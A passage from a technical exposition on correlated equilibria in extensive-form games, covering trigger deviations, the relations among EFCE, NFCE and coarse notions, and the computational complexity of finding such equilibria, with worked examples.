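The sum runs over every joint plan *s* in which the player's own part leads to *I* and recommends *a* there. The player's expected payoff is *u*(*s*) if everyone follows *s*, and *u*(*s*, *d*) if the player switches to *d* on reaching *I*. This constraint differs from the obedience constraint for one-shot games only in that the alternative to obeying is a plan for the rest of the game instead of a single action.

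In the concert example, Player 1 can hear three recommendations, so there are three triggers to check:

- **"Enter"**: obeying is worth 3/2. Stopping is worth 5/4. Player 1 could also enter and then choose a concert without advice, but even Bach would be worth only 1, because Player 2 goes there only half of the time.
- **"Bach"**: obeying is worth 2, and going to Stravinsky is worth 0.
- **"Stravinsky"**: obeying is worth 1, and going to Bach is worth 0.

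Obeying is better in every case, so the plan is an EFCE. When the player saw the full plan at the start, they could profit by stopping at the first move in response to the recommendation for the second. No trigger deviation allows this, because when choosing the first move, the player has not yet heard the second recommendation.

Trigger deviations also keep the number of cases manageable. In Kuhn poker, a player has 12 triggers, two for each information set, and each trigger has only a few replacement plans. If the player instead saw its full plan, it could swap any of its 64 plans for any of the other 63, which makes 4,032 cases.

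### Losing advice as a deterrent

A player who disobeys in an EFCE loses all later advice, which can be a considerable penalty. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* with two people going out together. Player 1 first chooses ordinary or upgraded seats for both. The upgrade is free, and Player 2 does not learn of the choice until later. Both then choose simultaneously between two events. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1, plus 1 each if the seats are upgraded. If they choose different events, both get 0.

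Suppose the mediator recommends ordinary seats and then sends both players to the same event, choosing each event with equal probability. Player 1's expected payoff is 1.5. It would be 2.5 if Player 1 could upgrade the seats and still hear which event to attend. But if the mediator stops advising Player 1 after the upgrade, Player 1 no longer knows where Player 2 is going. Its best option is then its own favourite event, where it gets 3 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is again 1.5, so it gains nothing by upgrading.

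The plan is therefore an EFCE, even though both players would be better off with the upgrade. A mediator designed to maximise welfare would recommend upgraded seats. But the same threat could also stop a player from taking something at the other players' expense, as long as the player needs the mediator's advice later. The threat doesn't work at the last move, since there is no later advice to lose.

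The literature is somewhat unclear about whether the mediator should keep advising a player who has disobeyed a recommendation. According to Morrill and colleagues, von Stengel has explained that players were originally meant to keep receiving recommendations whatever they had done before. In most later work, including Farina and Sandholm's *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020), the mediator stops advising a player who disobeys.

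The difference matters less than it seems, because a mediator can keep making recommendations without revealing any information. In the seating example, if Player 1 upgrades, the mediator could recommend Player 1's favourite event regardless of where it is sending Player 2. This is good advice for Player 1, who doesn't know Player 2's destination, but it doesn't help Player 1 find Player 2, so upgrading is still worth only 1.5.

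*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang, 2022) defines an equilibrium for mediators that keep giving recommendations after a player ignores one. In a *forgiving correlated equilibrium*, following the mediator's next recommendation is in a player's interest even if the player has ignored earlier ones. Zhang's example is Google Maps, which calculates a new route when a driver misses a turn. In an *autonomous correlated equilibrium*, an older notion, the mediator also keeps giving recommendations, but following them after a deviation may not be in the player's interest.

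Other players can also deter disobedience, if the mediator's plan gives them a way to notice it. Farina and colleagues computed the EFCEs with the highest welfare in two board games, a version of *Battleship* and a game in which a smuggler bargains with a sheriff. In these equilibria, certain sequences of moves worked as passcodes, like the letters in the job application game. A player who had disobeyed did not know the right passcode, and the other player responded to a wrong one with moves that hurt the offender. Such punishment is impossible in a one-shot game, where nobody moves after seeing what the others did.

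### How the notions are related

The main notions form a chain in which each is a special case of the next:

Nash equilibrium → NFCE → EFCE → EFCCE → NFCCE

A player who knows less has fewer ways to deviate. A player who has seen its full plan can carry out any trigger deviation, so if it has no profitable deviation, no trigger deviation is profitable either. A player who sees a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it can ignore the recommendation, so every EFCE is also an EFCCE.

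The highest achievable welfare can therefore only stay the same or rise along the chain. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019) introduced the EFCCE in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* and measured this maximum in several test games. In one version of the smuggling game, it was 9.08 for EFCE, 9.57 for EFCCE and 13.64 for NFCCE. In a small version of *Battleship*, it was −2.1 for both EFCE and EFCCE and 0 for NFCCE. In the card game Goofspiel, it was the same for all three. EFCE and EFCCE often had the same maximum, so most of the improvement came from making players commit before the game started.

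Players may not honour such a commitment voluntarily. Cheval and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose to quit, lead or follow. If either quits, each gets 2. If one leads and the other follows, the leader gets 5 and the follower 1. If both lead or both follow, each gets 0. The mediator tosses a coin to choose the leader, so each player expects 3. A player who refuses to take part can get at most 2.5, by always leading, so both sign up. But a player who then hears "follow" can get 2 by quitting instead of 1 by obeying.

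If players can back out after hearing their recommendation, at least one of them quits in every correlated equilibrium of this game, and welfare is 4 instead of 6. Players can reach the higher welfare of a coarse equilibrium only if something holds them to their commitments, which a mediator that only recommends actions cannot do.

The agent-form notions branch off from the chain. Every EFCE is an AFCE if the advice a player gets after deviating gives it no useful information. The converse fails because an AFCE only rules out gains from changing a single action. In a one-player game that Morrill and colleagues take from von Stengel and Forges, the player chooses "in" or "out", and chooses again if the first choice was "in". Choosing "in" twice gives a payoff of 1, and anything else gives 0. If the mediator recommends "out" both times, changing either action alone gains nothing, so this is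 an AFCE. But no sensible player would obey, because changing both actions gives a payoff of 1.

An AFCE need not be an NFCCE either, because the player in this game would refuse to commit to the mediator's plan. Conversely, the coin toss between leader and follower is an NFCCE but not an AFCE.

### Which notion suits which deployment

Agents that will be out of contact once they start need their full plans in advance, so the right notion for them is normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE). Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a traffic coordinator that sends complete routing policies to autonomous vehicles before they depart. Each vehicle can inspect its whole policy, decide whether to follow it, and then drive without further guidance. The mediator doesn't have to stay online or keep later recommendations secret.

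An NFCE is also the cautious choice when secrecy is doubtful. If an agent reads its later recommendations early, for instance because the operator stores them on a server the agent can access, an EFCE can fail in the same way as the concert plan. An NFCE still works, because each agent already knows its whole plan from the start. Like any correlated equilibrium, however, it can fail if the agent also reads the other agents' plans.

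A mediator that stays in contact with the agents can use an EFCE and give advice at each step, which may allow higher welfare, as in the job application game. It then needs to know which information set each agent has reached and be able to withhold useful advice from agents that disobey. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, choose EFCE as the target for a mediator that doesn't know the agents' payoffs at first and has to learn about them from the agents' play.

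Withholding advice from users who ignore it may be impractical. For example, any driver can restart a navigation service. In such cases, the operator should look for an equilibrium in which users have reason to follow the next instruction even if they have just ignored one.

The coarse notions suit services that agents must join before they receive any advice, and whose contracts or software then prevent them from backing out. The agent-form notions are appropriate only if different decision-makers handle the different steps and cannot coordinate their deviations. A single AI agent that plays the whole game for its owner can plan several deviations together, so an AFCE does not ensure that it will follow the recommendations.

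## Computing some correlated equilibrium

The easiest task for a mediator's operator is to find any correlated equilibrium, whatever its welfare. In chicken, this could be the equilibrium with a welfare of 10.5 or the one with 7.2. The task still matters because an operator who can't find any equilibrium can't find the best one either. If a table lists all the payoffs of a one-shot game, the linear program above solves both tasks. Difficulties arise when the table is too large to write down.

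### Polynomial time, NP and PPAD

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Doubling the length might then multiply the number of steps by 4 or 8. If the number of steps instead doubles with each item added to the input, it grows exponentially, and the algorithm soon becomes too slow to use.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found polynomial-time algorithms for the hardest questions in NP. The class does not fit the task of finding some equilibrium, because the answer to "Is there one?" is always yes.

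*PPAD*, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the problem that defines it, arrows join a huge set of points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One known point has an arrow out but none in. Following the arrows from there must eventually lead to a dead end, because the path cannot return to a point it has already visited. The problem is to find a dead end, and following the path may take exponentially many steps. PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to this one.

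A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and *PPAD-complete* if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it.

### How games outgrow their payoff tables

One cause is the number of players. Fifty players with two actions each have 2⁵⁰ joint actions, about 10¹⁵. Such a game may still have a short description, for example if each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours.

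The other cause is the number of plans. A player with two actions at each of *k* information sets has 2*ᵏ* plans, which is 1,024 for ten information sets and over a million for twenty. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, describe a family of two-player games in which the number of plans grows quickly. Both players first see the result of a coin toss. After heads, each player chooses between two actions without seeing the other's choice. After tails, they play up to six rounds of a matching game, in which each secretly picks 0 or 1. If the picks differ, the game ends and Player 2 wins. If they match, play continues, and Player 1 wins after six matches.

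A plan for the matching game needs a pick for every sequence of earlier agreements, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 information sets. The choice after heads adds one more. The tree has only 387 points, but each player has 2⁶⁴ plans, or about 18 billion billion. The linear program for a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) would need a variable for every pair of plans.

### Ellipsoid against hope

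Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) solved the problem for games with many players in *Computing correlated equilibria in multi-player games*. Their algorithm, "ellipsoid against hope", requires that the numbers of players and actions be at most polynomial in the length of the game's description, and that a player's expected payoff be fast to compute when everyone randomises independently. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010) state in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* that congestion games and many games on networks meet both requirements.

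With fifty players and two actions each, the linear program has 10¹⁵ variables but only 100 obedience constraints. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with one variable for each of the first program's constraints and one constraint for each of its variables. Here the dual has 100 variables, each a nonnegative weight on one way of disobeying. For each joint action, a constraint requires the weighted sum of the players' gains from disobeying to be at least 1.

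Weights that satisfied all these constraints would prove that the game has no correlated equilibrium. Whatever distribution the mediator used, the weighted gains from disobeying would average at least 1, so some player would want to disobey. Since every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, no such weights exist. The algorithm searches for them anyway, which explains its name, and builds an equilibrium from the record of its failure:

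1. It starts with a ball that would contain a solution if there were one, and tests the weights at the centre.
2. It treats each player's weights as rates of switching from one action to another, and finds the probabilities at which every action gains as much probability as it loses. If all players randomise independently with these probabilities, the weighted gains from disobeying add up to exactly 0. The dual requires at least 1, so the tested weights fail.
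3. The same distribution rules out all the weights on one side of a flat surface. The algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and tests the new centre.
4. After a polynomial number of tests, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, and the search stops.
5. The distributions recorded in step 2 now rule out all weights between them. By the theory of linear programming, some weighted average of these distributions must satisfy every obedience constraint. A small linear program, with one variable for each recorded distribution, finds it.

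In chicken, suppose a driver's weight is 2 for switching from "swerve" to "go" and 1 for switching back. The balancing probabilities are 1/3 for "swerve" and 2/3 for "go", since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. The driver then switches equally often in both directions. The other driver chooses independently, so the gains from switching one way cancel the losses from switching the other way. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes this step as finding the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, which is a routine calculation.

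The mediator picks one of the recorded distributions according to the weights from step 5, then draws each player's action separately from that distribution, so it never has to list 10¹⁵ probabilities.

The original algorithm had a numerical flaw. Jiang and Leyton-Brown report that Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a three-player game in which it could miss the exact equilibrium, although a small change was enough to get arbitrarily close to one. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed the flaw by replacing each distribution in step 2 with a single joint action. Their version chooses one action for each player in turn so that the expected weighted benefit of obeying never becomes negative. This produces an exact equilibrium that uses only a polynomial number of joint actions. A game with fifty players and two actions each always has an equilibrium that uses at most 101 joint actions.

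In Chicken, if all the weights are 1, both drivers start with probabilities of one half. The algorithm can fix the first driver's action as "swerve", because the expected benefit of obeying is then 0.5. It must then fix the second driver's action as "go", because the benefit is 3 if the second driver goes and −2 if both swerve. When the first driver swerves and the second goes, neither gains by switching, so this joint action alone rules out every set of nonnegative weights. The resulting equilibrium always recommends this joint action, which gives a welfare of 9. The method doesn't maximize welfare, so it can miss the equilibrium with a welfare of 10.5.

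### Applying the method to game trees

Extensive-form games fail the first requirement because players have exponentially many plans. *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (Huang and von Stengel, 2008) nevertheless adapts the algorithm to find an exact extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which players hear each recommendation only when they need it.

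An EFCE is easier to find than an NFCE partly because there are few triggers to check, as in Kuhn poker. The matching game with the coin toss has only 128 per player. Each trigger can be followed by very many replacement plans, but a program can find the best one without listing them all by working backwards from the end of the tree. In an NFCE, the player might react differently to each of the 2⁶⁴ plans that could be recommended.

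Farina and Pipis (2024) turned the approach into a general framework in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*. Φ is the set of rules by which a player may change its strategy. A distribution is a *Φ-equilibrium* if no player gains by using any rule in Φ, so a larger Φ means a stronger equilibrium.

### Learning an equilibrium by playing repeatedly

Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without anyone solving for it. Suppose they play the same game many times and adjust their strategies as they go. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, if it had changed its past strategies according to the best rule in some set. For a rule *φ* and *T* rounds, the gain is

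(1/*T*) × Σ [*uₜ*(*φ*(*sₜ*)) − *uₜ*(*sₜ*)],

where *sₜ* is the player's strategy in round *t* and *uₜ* is its payoff given what the others did in that round. The set of rules determines the kind of regret:

- *External regret* compares the player's results with those of one fixed strategy used in every round.
- *Trigger regret* allows any trigger deviation.
- *Swap regret* allows any rule that consistently replaces each strategy with some other one, such as going in every round in which the player swerved.

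Suppose two drivers play chicken eight times. Both swerve in four rounds, only the first swerves in two, and only the second swerves in the other two. If the first driver had gone in the six rounds where they swerved, they would have gained 1 in each of the four rounds where both swerved and lost 2 in each of the other two, for a total of 0. Swerving in the two rounds where they went would have been worse, so their swap regret is zero, as is the second driver's. The frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are the best correlated equilibrium of the game.

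If *μ* is the frequency of each joint action, a player's average gain from replacing one action with another is the left side of the obedience constraint with the sign reversed. So if every player has low swap regret, their average play nearly satisfies every obedience constraint. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that if every player's swap regret is at most *ε*, average play is an *ε*-NFCE, in which no rule for disobeying gains a player more than *ε*. Similarly, low trigger regret leads to an approximate EFCE, and low external regret to a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium.

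Average play is correlated even if the players randomise independently in every round, because their strategies change together over time. An operator can simulate such learners and use the record to run a mediator. The mediator picks a past round at random, without revealing which, then draws a strategy for each player from the probabilities that player used in that round and recommends it to them. Mediators can also try to influence real learners from outside, which is a different problem.

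A standard method for keeping swap regret low, published by Blum and Mansour in 2007, runs a separate learning algorithm for each action. The algorithm for "swerve" learns which action would have been the best replacement for swerving. Together, the algorithms produce rates of switching between actions, and the player chooses actions with the probabilities that balance these rates, as in step 2 of ellipsoid against hope. With *N* actions, this takes about *N*/*ε*² rounds, which is fast for a one-shot game but far too slow for a tree with 2⁶⁴ plans.

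Two papers from 2024, one by Peng and Rubinstein and the other by Dagan and colleagues, replaced *N* with its logarithm, which is at most about the size of the tree. The price is a much worse dependence on *ε*. Daskalakis and colleagues compare the number of rounds that the best known algorithms need in a tree with *m* points:

| Kind of regret | Equilibrium | Rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms |
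|---|---|---|
| **External** | NFCCE | *m*/*ε*² |
| **Trigger** | EFCE | *m*²/*ε*² |
| **Swap** | NFCE | *m* to the power 1/*ε* |

For a tree with 100 points and an *ε* of 0.1, these formulas give 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10²⁰. Halving *ε* multiplies the first two by four but squares the third.

### Between trigger deviations and full swaps

Some sets of rules are richer than the trigger deviations but still manageable. The best known is the set of linear rules, which defines the *linear correlated equilibrium*. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) note in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that every linear correlated equilibrium is also an EFCE. Every NFCE is a linear correlated equilibrium, because in an NFCE no player can gain by using any rule, including a linear one.

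Under a linear rule, a plan is a list of zeros and ones, and each entry of the new plan is a weighted sum of entries of the old one, possibly plus a constant. For example, suppose a vehicle will reach either junction A or junction B, depending on chance, and its plan contains a direction for each, *a* and *b*, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The rule "At A, turn the way the plan gives for B" is linear, because the new direction at A is *b*. It is not a trigger deviation, because a vehicle that receives its advice one junction at a time would not yet have received *b* when it reached A. The rule "At A, turn right if the plan gives the same direction for both junctions, and left otherwise" is not linear, because the new direction is 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab*, which includes the product of two entries.

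An EFCE can fail this stronger test, as the concert game shows. There, Player 1 profited from a full plan by entering if the concert was Bach and stopping if it was Stravinsky. This rule is linear, so the mediator's coin toss between the concerts is an EFCE but not a linear correlated equilibrium.

Farina and Pipis's framework finds linear correlated equilibria of extensive-form games in polynomial time. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) also covers nonlinear rules that can be described with a moderate number of parameters. These include polynomials of a fixed degree, such as the rule that multiplies *a* and *b*. But the number of parameters grows exponentially with the degree, so the method is not efficient for all rules.

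These algorithms rely on a generalised version of the balancing step. For any single rule *φ*, they need a distribution over strategies from which applying the rule gains nothing. One simple approximation is to start with any strategy *s*, apply the rule repeatedly to get *φ*(*s*), *φ*(*φ*(*s*)) and so on, and recommend each of the first *M* strategies equally often. Applying the rule to these recommendations shifts the sequence by one place, so the average payoff changes only because the first strategy drops out and a new one is added at the end. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, applying the rule gains at most 1/*M*.

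A linear correlated equilibrium is safer than an EFCE for an operator who has to reveal full plans in advance, but an agent may still profit by deviating. The equilibrium only rules out gains from linear deviations, and an agent that can work out its best response to a full plan is not restricted to those.

### Finding an NFCE: what is known at the end of 2026

Results from 2024 give an algorithm that approximates an NFCE in polynomial time for any fixed *ε*. Its running time grows exponentially as *ε* shrinks, so it is practical only for rough approximations.

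Faster learning algorithms cannot remove this obstacle entirely. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in some game trees with *d* end points, no learner can guarantee a swap regret below *ε* until the number of rounds is exponential in the smaller of *d*^(1/14) and *ε*^(−1/6), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes all its moves in advance. In the proof, the opponent draws plans at random from an exponentially large set, so the learner cannot guess a plan before it appears. The plans also have so little in common that doing well against one hardly helps against the next.

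The bound matters mainly for enormous games. For a tree with a million end points, *d*^(1/14) is about 2.7, and the exponential of that is about 15 rounds if the unknown constant is 1. The bound also applies only to learners that must cope with any sequence of payoffs, so an algorithm that knows the whole game and computes an equilibrium directly might still be fast.

One response is to aim for a weaker kind of regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proposes *profile swap regret* for two-player games, which efficient algorithms can keep low. As with ordinary swap regret, keeping it low ensures that an opponent cannot gain more by manipulating the learner than by committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond optimally. But the outcomes of such learning may be of no use to a mediator. For each player,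 there is a possible mediator that would give that player reason to follow its recommendations, but there may be no single mediator that works for both.

#### The evidence that the problem is hard

For a wider class of games, Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the mediator may use only a limited number of joint strategies. They start with a function *f* for which it is hard to find a *fixed point*, a point that *f* leaves unchanged. In their game, the first player chooses a point *x* and the second chooses a point *y*. The first wants *x* to match *y*, and the second wants *y* to match *f*(*x*). In a Nash equilibrium where neither player randomises, *x* = *y* = *f*(*x*), so *x* is a fixed point.

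A correlated equilibrium requires only a *fixed set*, which is a set of points where each point is an average of values that *f* takes on the set. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a small and sufficiently accurate fixed set is as hard as finding a fixed point. The size limit matters because anyone can get an approximate fixed set by applying *f* repeatedly and recording a long enough chain of points.

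Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to *polytope games*, in which players choose points in flat-faced solids and each payoff is linear in each player's choice. The result is unconditional for exponentially fine precision, but for moderate precision it depends on a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but they will not rely on it until human experts have verified it. Extensive-form games are polytope games with a special structure that might make them easier, so the result does not settle how hard they are.

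Cheval and colleagues address game trees directly. They prove that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD for any number of players with perfect recall, which means that it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a problem in PPAD.
2. Rewrite each player's strategy as a lottery over a small number of full plans.
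3. Combine these lotteries into a short list of joint plans with probabilities, while keeping the gain from every possible deviation the same. In a tree with *N* end points, the list needs at most 1 + *N*(*N* − 1) joint plans.
4. Solve a linear program that adjusts the probabilities on the list until no deviation gains anything at all. The approximation in step 1 is accurate enough to guarantee that this is possible.

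They also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the number of joint plans must stay below a specified limit, roughly the square of the tree's size. The proof uses the game with the coin toss. After tails, Player 1 wants to match and Player 2 wants to differ, so in any NFCE, neither player's full plan can reveal anything about the other's picks after tails. Each player has 64 possible sequences of six picks, so the mediator needs at least 64 × 64 = 4,096 joint plans.

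The limit for this tree is 65 × 65 = 4,225. Under that limit, the players' choices after heads must be almost independent, and therefore close to a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is easy to find when each player has two actions. But the choice after heads can be replaced with any two-player game, with a longer matching game to go with it, and finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a large game is PPAD-hard.

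A real mediator need not keep to this limit, since it can use a longer list or a short program that samples from a vast number of joint plans. Nobody knows whether finding an NFCE of a game tree is still PPAD-hard without the limit, or with a looser one, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody knows either whether an algorithm can find an *ε*-NFCE in time polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/*ε*, even for two players.

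### An efficient algorithm for Markov games

The problem is easier if the players can always see the current situation. In a *Markov game*, all players observe the current state, choose actions simultaneously and receive payoffs. The game then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on their actions. For games with a fixed number of stages, Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* that is efficient when there are few players.

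The algorithm uses a *constant-expectation correlated equilibrium* at each stage, in which obeying has the same expected payoff whatever the recommendation. This avoids a problem with solving the last stage first and working backwards using the average value of each later state. That method fails in the concert game, where entering is worth more to Player 1 after one recommendation than after the other.

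The concert game has such an equilibrium. The mediator sends both players to Bach, both to Stravinsky, or each to their own favourite, with probability 1/3 each. If Player 1 hears "Bach", Player 2 will be there half of the time, so the expected payoff from obeying is 1. If Player 1 hears "Stravinsky", Player 2 will certainly be there, and obeying again gives 1. The same is true for Player 2 with the concerts reversed, and neither player gains by disobeying. Seeing the recommendation early no longer helps Player 1, who would stop and take 5/4 whichever recommendation they saw. However, making the payoffs constant reduces the players' total expected payoff at the concerts from 3 to 2.

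With all total payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state in the last stage, it tries every combination of target payoffs for the players on a fine grid. For each combination, a linear program looks for a correlated equilibrium in which every recommendation is worth its target, to within one step of the grid. At least one combination always works.
2. It treats the targets it has found as the values of those states, adds them to the payoffs of the stage before, and repeats the procedure until it reaches the first stage.
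3. The mediator draws a joint recommendation for each state, independently of the other states, and gives each player its complete plan.

A player that reads its whole plan learns almost nothing about which states will be worth more to it. It therefore has almost no reason to change an earlier move, so the result is an *ε*-NFCE.

With *S* states, *H* stages, *n* players and at most *A* actions each, the running time is *S*(*AH*/*ε*)^O(*n*), times a polynomial in the length of the numbers in the input. The exponent O(*n*) is at most proportional to *n*. With ten stages and an *ε* of 0.1, the grid has a spacing of 0.01, which gives about 10,000 combinations of targets per state for two players and about 10²⁰ for ten.

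Anagnostides and colleagues show that this growth is hard to avoid if the mediator draws its recommendations independently for each state. The problem is then PPAD-hard for many players, even with two stages, and for three players if *ε* is exponentially small. Correlating the recommendations across states might help, but nobody has shown that it does. The algorithm also doesn't extend to games with hidden information. In those games, what a player should do in one part of the tree can depend on what happens in another, so the mediator can't solve each state separately.

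## Computing the best correlated equilibrium

A mediator can raise welfare only if its operator finds a good equilibrium, but the algorithms above may return one the players could have reached on their own, or a worse one. In the job application game, for example, rejecting every applicant is an EFCE with a welfare of 6, while the password scheme reaches 10.

### The threshold problem

Complexity theorists usually study a yes-or-no version of the task, called the *threshold problem*. The input is a game and a number, and the question is whether some equilibrium of a given kind has at least that much welfare. Anyone who can find the best equilibrium can answer this question, so finding the best equilibrium is at least as hard as solving the threshold problem.

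For a one-shot game with a payoff table, the linear program finds the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. The problem is harder for game trees. Cheval and colleagues collected the known results for trees with perfect recall and proved several of the missing ones. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP.

| Equilibrium | Two players, with no chance moves or only ones that both see | Any number of players, any chance moves |
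|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| **NFCE** | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
| **EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE** | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| **AFCE, AFCCE** | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The class ∃ℝ contains the questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It lies between NP and *PSPACE*, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. *EXPTIME* is the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time, and it includes PSPACE.

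An algorithm can find the best NFCE in exponential time by writing out the payoff table for all full plans and solving the linear program. Cheval and colleagues proved that the threshold problem for NFCE is PSPACE-hard. In later work on finding any NFCE, they report that Florian Horn strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness in 2026. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so finding the best NFCE has none either. Nobody has proved this for NP-complete problems.

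These results require both chance moves and an unbounded number of players. Cheval and colleagues had also claimed PSPACE-hardness for games without chance moves, but they found a gap in the argument and withdrew the claim. For those games, the best result is still the NP-hardness that von Stengel and Forges proved in 2008.

In one-shot games, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than the best Nash equilibrium. In game trees, the best normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) is at least as hard to compute as the best Nash equilibrium, and probably harder. Finding the best NFCE is also much harder than finding an arbitrary one, which is a problem in PPAD.

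The threshold problem for EFCE is in NP because every "yes" answer has a short proof. Only a polynomial number of probabilities matter. These are the probabilities that the recommended plans lead to each end point of the tree, and the corresponding probabilities if one player has disobeyed a particular recommendation. A short list of joint plans can reproduce any achievable combination of these probabilities, and a computer can then check the welfare and every trigger deviation. This argument fails for NFCE because a player can respond differently to every full plan.

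Weaker obedience constraints don't always make the problem easier. Every EFCE is an AFCE, yet finding the best AFCE is NP-hard even for two players without chance moves. Approximation can be hard too. According to Cheval and colleagues, earlier work showed that finding the best NFCCE in games with chance moves is *APX-hard*, meaning that even getting within some fixed percentage of the highest welfare is NP-hard.

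### Why private information makes the problem hard

A proof in Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022), *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, suggests a simple example. Two players have to fill *k* seats on a committee whose members must all know one another. Chance privately gives each player a seat number, and each player names a person for that seat. Both players get 1 if they have the same seat and name the same person, or if they have different seats and name two people who know each other. Otherwise, both get 0.

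The players always get the same payoff, so if a joint plan always succeeds, neither has a reason to disobey. Such a plan exists only if some *k* people all know one another. Finding such a group, called a *clique*, is a standard NP-hard problem. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a mediator can reach a welfare of 2 in this game would therefore also quickly decide whether there is a clique.

The problem is hard because each player hears only one of the two seat numbers, so the person named for seat 1 has to fit the other player's answers for all the seats at once. If both players heard both numbers, the mediator could treat each pair of seats separately, and any two acquaintances would work for two different seats.

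### When the best plan needs a billion entries

Cheval and colleagues prove PSPACE-hardness with a small game whose best NFCE uses exponentially many joint plans. A simplified version has one player who chooses 30 binary digits and 30 guessers, one for each digit. Chance picks one of two kinds of test:

- **Memory:** one of the guessers must name one of the digits that come before their own. Welfare is 1 if the guesser is right and 0 otherwise.
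- **Bet:** a guesser may bet on their own digit, gaining 1 if they are right and losing 1 if they are wrong, or decline and get 0. Welfare is 1 if they decline and 0 if they bet.

An extra player who makes no decisions receives whatever payoff brings welfare to these levels. The person choosing the digits is asked for one digit and doesn't know which test it is for.

To reach a welfare of 1, the mediator must ensure that every possible test succeeds. The plan for the tenth guesser must therefore contain the first nine digits, in case of a memory test, and tell the guesser to decline the bet. In an NFCE, the guesser reads this whole plan in advance. If the first nine digits made the tenth more likely to be 0 than 1, the guesser would bet on 0. So each digit must be a fair coin toss whatever the earlier digits are, which makes all 2³⁰ sequences equally likely.

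The game tree has only 1,920 end points, but its best NFCE needs over a billion joint plans. Cheval and colleagues proved a bound for finding any NFCE, which implies that some NFCE of the same game needs at most about 3.7 million.

An EFCE avoids the problem because a guesser who is offered a bet has heard only the advice to decline and knows nothing about the earlier digits. The mediator can therefore toss a single coin and make all the digits 0 or all of them 1. Each digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the bet is worth nothing. The mediator needs only two joint plans.

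An NFCE with a long list of joint plans can still be practical to run. For the 30-digit NFCE, a mediator could toss 30 coins. In the full proof, only some of the digits have a guesser who can bet. The mediator can choose each of the others based on the digits before it, and together the digits must satisfy a logical formula. A welfare of 1 is possible only if the mediator has a suitable response to every sequence of coin tosses. Deciding whether such responses exist is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, so there is probably no short general recipe for the best NFCE.

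### Correlation plans

Algorithms for the best EFCE avoid listing joint plans by using a more compact description, the *correlation plan*, which von Stengel and Forges introduced for two players. A correlation plan is built from *sequences*. A player's sequence is an action at one information set, together with the player's earlier actions that led there. A player who has not yet moved has the empty sequence.

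A correlation plan gives, for each relevant pair of sequences (one from each player), the probability that the mediator's joint plan includes all the actions in both. A pair is *relevant* if the information sets where the two sequences end can lie on the same path through the tree, or if one of the sequences is empty. In the game with the coin toss and six matching rounds, each player has 2⁶⁴ full plans, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of plans. But each player has only 129 sequences, so a correlation plan has at most 129 × 129 = 16,641 entries.

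These entries are enough to compute both welfare and the gain from any trigger deviation, and both are linear in them. Finding the best EFCE is therefore a linear program, provided that linear constraints can describe which lists of probabilities a mediator can actually produce. Some constraints are obvious. The entry for two empty sequences is 1. For an information set *I* of one player and a relevant sequence *t* of the other,

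Σ *v*[(*I*, *a*), *t*] = *v*[*s*, *t*],

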